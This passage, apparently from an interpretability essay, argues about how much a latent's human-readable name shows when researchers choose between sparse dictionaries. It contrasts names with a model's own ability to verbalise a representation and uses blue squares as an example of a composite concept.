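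A good name is evidence that a latent follows a recognisable pattern in text, but it can't show that the pattern is an atom or that the model learned to use it. The model's own ability to put a representation into words is better evidence, because the swaps show that its answers depend on that representation. But the line-break experiment means that we can't require this ability for every concept.

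Names are mainly a convenience when choosing between dictionaries. If two dictionaries predict the effects of interventions equally well, a researcher has good reason to use the one with clearer names, and "blue" and "square" are easier to work with than nine coloured shapes. But if a component of the network is active only on blue squares, the researcher still needs the composite concept to explain that component, whether or not the concept has a name.
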